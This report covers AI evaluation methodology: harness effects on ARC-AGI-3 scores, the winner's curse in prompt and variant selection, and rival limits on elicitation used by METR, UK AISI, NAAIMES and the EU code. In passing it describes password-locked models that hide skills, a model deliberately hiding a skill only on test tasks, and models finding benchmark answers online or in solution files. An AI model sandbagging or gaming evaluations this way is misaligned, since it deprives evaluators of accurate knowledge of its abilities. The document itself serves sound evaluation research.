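By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider. It gives the model a plain-text record of the game and of its own visible replies, in which the model can leave itself notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a provider built for its own model. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this means keeping the hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarizing long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that are not public, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

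| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI said the 99.9% score saturated the benchmark. Many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, including launch coverage by the technology site TNW, which later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every model plays under the same conditions and chooses what to write down.

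The 62.7% therefore supports the claim that Astra plays far better than Sol under equal conditions. The 99.9% shows how well Astra plays when combined with OpenAI's software, which is how customers use it. With the Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Neither figure measures general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

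The bottom row of the table helps show what the Adapter contributes. If the model does no hidden reasoning at this setting, the harness had none to keep, so most of the 61-point gap would come from the summaries or the format of the conversation. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Taking the gap apart

In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash throughout and changed the harness in steps. He tested it on four public games with a large published gap between the two harnesses.

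| Old parts of the game record | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (close to Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing deletion with a summary closed 86% of the gap without any hidden reasoning. The model wrote the summaries itself, so they contained only what it had already seen or worked out. A single sentence invites the model to take notes by telling it to include in its reply whatever it chooses to carry forward. Removing that sentence led to a 27-point drop, though in some games the space allowed for summaries also changed at that step.

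These shares are rough, as Lencevicius stresses, because each average rests on one run per game. Two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58.17 and 18.11. In another case, using the other of two runs lowers the share due to kept reasoning from 57% to 35%. The evidence that memory matters is much stronger than the evidence for how much each part of it contributes.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how a difference in memory can look like a difference in skill. A small OpenAI model had to choose among ten options using a fact it had seen much earlier. It was right in all 200 episodes when the whole record was available. When the harness dropped old material, the model was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200, about chance, if it couldn't. The model's ability to use the fact was the same throughout, and only the harness had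 changed.

Lencevicius also cites work by Mehta and Datta, who found in 2026 that crudely deleting old material cut success on simulated household tasks from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping only the model's plan did not restore the original success rate. However, a competitor in ARC Prize's own contest added one component at a time to a harness and found that almost none improved on the starting point.

### Revealed or supplied

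There is a strong case that Astra's higher score reflects its own ability. The Adapter contains no hints about the games and makes the same change in all of them, so under METR's rule the gain would count as the model's own. Human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, which the Standard harness prevented Astra from doing.

In ARC Prize's view, the test also measures whether a model can decide what to remember, which is part of learning an unfamiliar game. The Standard harness lets a model write down whatever it likes, and Astra used this well, inventing a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize believes a truly general system should be able to win under these conditions. A provider's memory software also performs part of the task, and since ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning it preserves, outsiders have to take its contents partly on trust.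 There is no evidence that it contained anything about the games.

Both sides can be right because they are judging different systems. Ranking models requires equal conditions, but finding out what a user could do with Astra requires testing it with the harness that users will have. For a safety evaluator, the lower score would be a serious underestimate.

Tools are a further step away from the bare model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model execute code. In a game resembling a maze with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the guards' patrols. Astra came up with the ideas, but the computer executed them quickly and exactly, and ARC Prize attributes the result jointly to the model and its tools. By policy, ARC Prize tests models without tools unless a test's published settings specify otherwise.

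Harnesses built by outsiders are the hardest to judge. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that by its own measurement Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This would be good evidence of hidden ability if the builders had no access to the games beforehand. Prior access would make it weak evidence, because the program that replays human moves scores even higher on the public set.

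Running a harness with a different model helps show how much the harness supplies. The replay program would score 100% with any model, or with none, but the Provider Adapter would not. In ARC Prize's published runs on the 25 public games, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed none with the Standard harness and nine with its Adapter. Better memory handling still left most of the games unfinished, so Astra's near-perfect score can't come from memory handling alone. The comparison is loose, since each provider has its own Adapter and Astra played a different set of games. ARC Prize's policy now describes the public set as harder than the one Astra played, although its March paper called it easier.

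## How much of a best prompt's score comes from selection?

How much selection adds to the best prompt's score depends mainly on the number of prompts tried and the number of questions used to compare them. If 100 equally good prompts make independent errors on a 200-question test, the best one scores about nine points above its true accuracy by luck, even if no prompt contains any answers.

### The winner's curse in numbers

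Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% with each of 100 prompts. On a test of 200 questions, each score has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. Some prompts score above 50% and some below, and the researcher keeps the highest. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the middle, and 2.5 × 3.5 is about 9. So the researcher reports about 59%, and the same prompt then scores about 50% on new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The table shows the expected overstatement in points for other searches.

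| Prompts tried | 50 questions | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

These figures are too high for most real searches, because researchers usually score all prompts on the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all the scores rise together without changing which prompt wins. Only error that differs between prompts causes the bias. If the prompts share half of the error variance, the bias shrinks from nine points to about six (8.9 × √0.5).

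Some prompts are also truly better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real as

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the prompts' true accuracies and e is the part of the noise that differs between prompts. If both are 3.5 points, the best of 100 leads by about 12 points on average, and about 6 of them are real. The search has found a better prompt, but its score exaggerates how much better.

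### How much of the test gets into the result

If the 100 prompts existed before anyone scored them, the test can affect the result only through the researcher's choice of which prompt to keep. Choosing one of N prompts conveys at most log₂ N bits about the test, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 prompts and 10 bits for 1,024.

Selection can raise a score a lot with only a few bits. Suppose the 200 questions are yes-or-no questions and the model guesses at random. Six bits could spell out the answers to six questions, which adds only about three correct answers, because the model would have guessed the other three anyway. Picking the best of 100 prompts takes under seven bits and adds about 18, because the chosen prompt's guesses are slightly more likely to be right on every question. On average, selection among N prompts can add at most √(ln N / 2n), where n is the number of questions, or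 10.7 points here. This is the earlier bound by prompt length, with the same prior for all N prompts.

A search can pass more information from the scores into the final prompt if it writes new prompts after scoring the old ones. If it runs for 20 rounds and each round keeps either the current prompt or one of four rewrites, the choices can pass on at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. This limit doesn't apply if the search also reads the failed questions and their correct answers, because it can then write the answers into the prompt.

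### Early evidence

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers who reported in-context learning from a few examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They tested prompt selection without this extra data. For each relation in the LAMA collection of facts, they chose among about 12 wordings using only five examples. One method was to hold out each example in turn and measure how well the model predicted it when given the other four.

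The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Some of the gap to the best prompt may be luck, since Perez and colleagues identified that prompt by its held-out accuracy. Still, a user who chooses a prompt with five examples can't expect it to score as well as one chosen with hundreds.

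*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compares prompts that differ only in formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and option numbering. Across 53 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of ten random formats had a median of 7.5 points, and for one task and model it reached 76. Noise probably explains part of the median, because with 1,000 questions per task, ten equally good formats with independent errors would differ by up to about 5 points from best to worst. It can't explain a gap of 76 points. Formatting also affected which model scored higher. When one of two Llama-2 models led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14% of the time.

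### Measurements from 2026

Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection questions. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions not used for selection. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

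The bias can also affect later rounds. Because the program reuses the same questions, an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and every later rewrite has to beat that score. The loop may therefore reject real improvements, though Hu and Tang could not establish how many.

They ran the same kind of check on GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier. The table shows the average gain in points over the starting prompt, with 16 validation questions.

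| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting messages to a bank (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so this result doesn't contradict them. With 256 validation questions, the two columns differed by at most 3 points. But the prompts were no better than those found with the smaller set, possibly because the smaller set left enough of the budget for about ten times as much search.

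Other studies point in the same direction. Across 17 optimized prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development questions but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out ones. Selection from a small set can still work. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search used 24 tasks to choose a prompt that raised the average score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

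Larger tests reduce the problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on the questions used to select it. Much of this gap is probably not due to luck, because the reference value is an average over all the shortlisted prompts, weighted only slightly toward the better ones, and so tends to be lower than the best prompt's true accuracy. When they picked the winner on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, the average score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both.

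### Twenty-seven variants and one published score

The same arithmetic applies when a company chooses among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operators let some companies test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are ranked on the leaderboard.

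Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. To see how much luck can contribute, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper also simulates the benefit of testing many variants but gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

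Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's result depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new users vote. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, and that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows.

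The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. If the intervals of about 20 points each way are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high when it was chosen. Arena is right that the bias fades, as long as most of the votes behind the published score are cast after the choice. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first reply didn't address the problem of choosing the best of many variants. He added that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how good a company's models usually are.

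### Choosing a prompt to get a conclusion

Selection can also distort research that uses models as tools. Social scientists increasingly have models label many texts, then use the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. For 2,361 hypotheses, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

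| Wrong conclusion | At least one model and prompt led to it | Average frequency for a single model, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| An effect where there was none | 94.4% | 26% to 33% |
| No effect where there was one | 98.1% | 32% to 59% |
| An effect in the opposite direction | 68.3% | 4% to 16% |

The middle column shows how often a dishonest researcher could produce a false effect by choosing among around 90 combinations. Even with only the seven best models, the researcher could do so in 69.7% of cases. The right-hand column shows the risk of error for an honest researcher who uses one model and a reasonable prompt. Large models made fewer errors, but the best of them still had an overall error rate of 31%.

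### Two questions that one search can answer

An evaluator may want to know whether any prompt gets a model to succeed. Like reachability, this is a question about existence, so trying many prompts is the right way to answer it. If one prompt in 1,000 leads a model to a proof that a checker accepts, and the prompt did not supply the proof, the 999 failures don't make the proof less valid.

Wide searches do find better prompts. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), testing five new prompts at each step and keeping the best improved results significantly over accepting new prompts untested, but testing just one did not. The benefit therefore came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, and less from rejecting bad ones.

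The other question is how well the model performs, and the best score is a misleading measure of that. If the best of 100 prompts scores 59% on yes-or-no questions, luck is enough to explain the score, so it isn't evidence that any of the prompts beats guessing. Testing the winning prompt on new questions would show how well the model performs with it and whether it beats guessing.

Searching on the test problems themselves can make the two questions hard to separate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) distinguishes harness improvements that carry over to new tasks from solutions the search found only for the tested tasks. It compares automatic searches for better harnesses with giving the agent more attempts at the same total cost. According to Hu and Tang, the searches did not consistently do better.

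### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to score the winning prompt once on a second set of held-out problems. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the bias on average and cut the typical error in a loop's reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. If a researcher instead scores ten finalists on 200 new questions and reports the best, the bias can again reach 5 points.

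When questions are scarce, researchers can split them many times, each time choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other, and then average the scores. Zhang and colleagues do this with their weighted shortlists. The average describes how well the procedure of tuning and choosing tends to perform, not how accurate any one prompt is.

Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt have helped less. *PACE* (2026) proposes accepting a change only when a statistical test shows that it probably beats the current version. Hu and Tang tried several rules of this kind, and over whole runs none did better than keeping whichever prompt scored higher. One fixed test missed most of the available gain on TREC.

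A single prompt with a true accuracy of 50% has less than a 1% chance of scoring 59% or more on 200 questions. Among 100 independent prompts with that accuracy, the chance that at least one does so is about half. Reporting how many prompts were tried takes almost no effort, but counting them accurately is difficult because people forget informal attempts. Copying a prompt from an earlier study also adds all of that study's attempts on the same benchmark to the count. Baumann and colleagues recommend listing every combination of model and prompt, and registering the choices before the study begins. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every private score permanently and limit the number of variants each company tests at once.

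Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats instead of one score. Users can see from the range what to expect if they write their own prompts. But the range widens as researchers add formats, so ranges from 10 formats and from 300 are not comparable, though medians are.

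## What limits on prompts have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Researchers and evaluators have proposed limits on a prompt's length, the effort spent finding it, the information it supplies, the problems it must work on, and what its writer may know about the answers. The same prompt often passes one limit and fails another. Each limit leads evaluators to credit some models with skills they lack or to miss skills they have. Testing organisations mostly combine a limit on effort with a test on held-out problems.

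### Five kinds of limit

1. Length. Bhargava and colleagues count a target as reachable only if a prompt of at most k tokens produces it, and k was 10 in their experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues' compression ratio sets a relative limit, under which the prompt must be shorter than the text it produces.
2. Search effort. A prompt counts only if the user in question could have found it within a budget of attempts, computation or working time. METR, UK AISI and the EU's code of practice for AI developers use versions of this limit.
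3. Information. The prompt value must stay below a threshold. Pass sets no threshold in *The Value of a Prompt*, so anyone who wants a pass-or-fail rule has to choose one.
4. Held-out problems. The prompt must also raise the score on new problems.
5. No access to the answers. Nobody who writes or chooses the prompt may have the answers to the test questions, and neither may a program that scores candidate prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues' related rule is that a reasonable prompt must not itself provide the skill.

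The limits have different purposes. Bhargava and colleagues limited prompt length because short prompts need less computation and memory, not to determine where an answer came from. Pass rejects token counts as a measure of a prompt's contribution, since a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt can be useless or harmful. His own measure follows an idea from cryptography, where a conversation is shown to reveal no secret if someone without the secret could have generated the same conversation efficiently. Pass similarly asks how hard it would be for the model to produce the output without the prompt.

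### What evaluators and regulators ask for

METR's guidelines aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after moderate elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator improves the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks, then scores the model on separate test tasks. The practice phase can end when the evaluator has addressed all major types of failure, or the five most important causes of failure if new types keep appearing.

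Besides spurious failures and real limitations, METR has a third category, tradeoffs, for failures whose easy fix could cause trouble on other tasks. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. A reminder to hurry would help, but it could cause careless mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators may repair such failures during the final test, or fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain.

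At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that a team trying 100 strategies would find one that brings large gains within a week. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. The word "predictably" matters for prompts because nobody can predict which gibberish string a search will find.

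Under the protocol's budgets, a small team should be able to carry out the whole evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars. For each task, the model gets computation worth at least twice the human labour the task would take. If a task takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour, the model gets at least $1,600 of computation. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* acknowledges that evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly classify failures as spurious, since they may count those attempts as successes.

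UK AISI's checklist includes establishing a baseline, keeping test data from leaking into the experiment, and trying every prompting technique that could help. Researchers also report failed attempts to one another. The Institute's public summary sets no maximum number of attempts. It relates the amount of effort to the kind of malicious user under study, including how much computation that user could access.

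The most detailed rules on held-out problems come from a network of government institutes whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting a test into three parts that share no questions:

- Two to five questions for trying things out by hand.
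- 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings.
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, including those they discarded. The percentages are only a starting point, and NAAIMES notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. On a 200-question test, the final part would contain 40 to 60 questions. With 50 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the test could detect only large gains.

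The EU's rules say most about effort. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its safety chapter applies to models that could pose risks to society as a whole. Companies that sign it promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, including prompt engineering and further training. They must at least match two things:

- The elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
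- The model's expected use, for example the same tools and surrounding software.

Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, and companies should give testers enough computation for long runs and repeats. The code doesn't quantify what misusers could do, except in a glossary definition of one kind of hacker group (about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million), which concerns break-ins. The appendix on evaluations has no rule about task-specific hints. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

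Less is public about what developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reports of eight companies with the EU requirement. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and "pass@5" results in some weapons-related tests. Under pass@5, a model solves a question if at least one of five attempts is right, so a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt scores about 67%.

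The higher figure is fair if the user can tell which attempt worked, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. A novice may not be able to tell with a long answer about biology, in which case the grader supplies up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information that the novice lacks. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post with advice for AI companies, recommends allowing many attempts where this fits the threat, such as in coding. For other tasks, it suggests either allowing many attempts or using a weaker technique, such as a vote among the model's own answers.

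### Six cases under the same rules

Suppose that a model gives the right four-digit answer to a certain type of question one time in 16. Here are six ways to get a better result:

- Stated answer: the prompt is "Say 4042", and the model always complies.
- Searched string: a program tries 26,000 variants and finds ten tokens that raise the chance of the right answer to one question to 1/2.
- General instruction: "Let's think step by step" raises the success rate to 1/4 on all questions of this type.
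- Thousand examples: solved problems by experts raise the rate to 3/4 on all questions of this type.
- Expert's hint: eight tokens about one particular question raise its chance to 1/2.
- Best of 500: a researcher scores 500 short instructions, all equally useless, on the same 200 questions. The best scores about 12% by luck.

The table shows whether each result counts as evidence of the model's ability. The thresholds are ten tokens, 100 attempts and 2 bits per answer.

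| Case | At most 10 tokens | Shorter than the answer | At most 100 attempts | At most 2 bits | Works on new problems | No access to answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Searched string | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| General instruction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thousand examples | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert's hint | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Depends |
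| Best of 500 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The relative length limit works for song lyrics and book chapters, where a short prompt can't contain the output. But it rejects every prompt for the four-digit answer, even the general instruction, because the answer is only a few tokens long. The ten-token limit accepts every short prompt, including the one that states the answer, and would do so for any answer that fits into a few tokens.

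The lucky winner among the 500 instructions falls within the information limit, because a rise from 6% to 12% is worth just under 1 bit per answer and choosing one of 500 prompts passes on at most 9 bits about the whole test. Prompt value can't be used to detect a statistical fluke, but testing the prompt on new questions would expose it.

The rules split most evenly on the thousand examples. The examples are far too long for either length limit, and at 3.6 bits per answer they exceed the information limit. But they took one attempt, they work on new questions, and their writers never saw the test. Greenblatt and colleagues would probably want to know whether the examples contain the skill, as a dictionary does for translation, which the table doesn't show.

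The verdict on the expert's hint depends on how the expert came up with it. The expert had access to the answer if they worked it out and then chose the most useful first step, but not if they gave the first advice that came to mind. Under METR's rule, the hint earns no credit in either case unless it also works as general advice.

### How each limit goes wrong

A prompt can meet a length limit and still supply the answer through a compact key, such as the four-token key described earlier, if the model can decode it. The limit also rejects prompts that are long for harmless reasons. Instructions for using a tool may take thousands of tokens and contain nothing about the solution. A model that plays a game needs a record of its own moves, and a ten-token limit would stop it from playing.

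Effort limits may not count work done before counting began. Someone who already has the answer can write it into a prompt in one attempt. Several teams can also each stay within the limit and publish only the best result among them. A limit can also lead an evaluation to miss a real skill if the model shows it only when given a string that no search within the limit would find. The password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* were built to have such skills. METR suggests, but doesn't require, running the entire evaluation on such a model and checking that the lock doesn't lower the score.

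An evaluator can get around the information limit by changing the baseline. If the baseline prompt already contains the hint, adding it again makes almost no difference, so its measured value falls to nearly zero. The limit can also reject the most ordinary elicitation. If a model almost never solves a type of problem immediately but solves half of them when told to reason, the instruction may count as ten bits or more, although it contains no information about any particular problem.

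Testing a prompt on held-out problems rules out answer keys and lucky prompts, but not a prompt that teaches a full method. It is also hard to decide how closely the held-out problems should resemble those used to develop the prompt. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this difficulty for fine-tuning. If the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, the model may learn the skill during the experiment. If they differ a lot, a model that deliberately hides a skill may hide it only on the test tasks. A long prompt full of examples carries at least the first risk, that of teaching the skill. Some achievements have no held-out set. A proof of a famous conjecture is a single output, and the prompt that produced it may never work on anything else.

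A rule about what the prompter knows can fail because the model may get the answer from another source. NAAIMES lists models that search the internet for a benchmark's answers and models that find solution files in the test environment. A model may also have learned the answers in training. METR says developers should not train a model on solutions to the test tasks, and suggests checking for memorization by looking for word-for-word quotation or for high scores despite poor reasoning. METR does not exclude a task as memorized on the basis of high scores alone.

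Taken literally, the rule is also too strict, since it would exclude "Let's think step by step" if a teacher who knows every answer wrote it. A better test is whether someone without the answers could have written the same prompt. They clearly could have written a general instruction, but almost certainly not a string that a program found by scoring 26,000 candidates against the right answer.

### A determined user and an ordinary buyer

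To estimate what a determined user could get from a model, safety evaluators can use what Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, in which a test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The result is a credible upper limit if the team is more capable than those people. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. It is therefore fair for the team to try thousands of prompts if the attackers could do the same.

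It isn't fair to assume that the user already has the answer, because such a user gains nothing from the model. But searching for a prompt doesn't always require the answer. Someone who wants to break into a computer can run each program the model writes and see whether it works. If a string found this way makes the model write a working attack, it would count as evidence of what a determined user could obtain, even if ordinary users would never find it. The string in the table is rejected partly because the search for it required the right number.

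The expertise in a prompt also has to match the user's. If the attackers include trained chemists, a chemist's hint belongs in the test if it uses only what such a person would know. If they are novices, the same hint inflates the result. A more direct method is a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who rely on something like an internet search. NAAIMES mentions such studies but leaves them outside its recommendations. They avoid guessing which prompts people would write, but they take many participants and much more time.

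A limit on search effort also needs a date, because a month of work may uncover more today than it did last year. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep searching, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". If the model stays on the company's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve.

A company that wants a model to answer customers' letters cares instead about typical performance, with prompts its staff would write and letters like the ones it receives. One success in 500 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. But long prompts and prior knowledge are not objections here. If the company has a thousand letters with good replies, it can put them in the prompt every time, and it doesn't care whether the model could have written such replies without them.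 It can also try 500 prompts and use the best one, as long as it tests that prompt on new letters.

According to NAAIMES, evaluators comparing models should always grade their outputs in the same way, but how strictly they should standardise prompts depends on the purpose. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so identical prompts can understate what the second model could do. ARC Prize's two harnesses address this problem in different ways.

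The verdict depends so much on the limit that an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. In the table, the thousand examples count as evidence under only three of the six rules. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them. NAAIMES likewise considers it best practice to write down, review and approve the experiments before the evaluators begin work with the model. For prompts, such a plan would state whose abilities the test represents, how many prompts the evaluators may try, what the prompt writers may know, and which questions they will hold back until the end.
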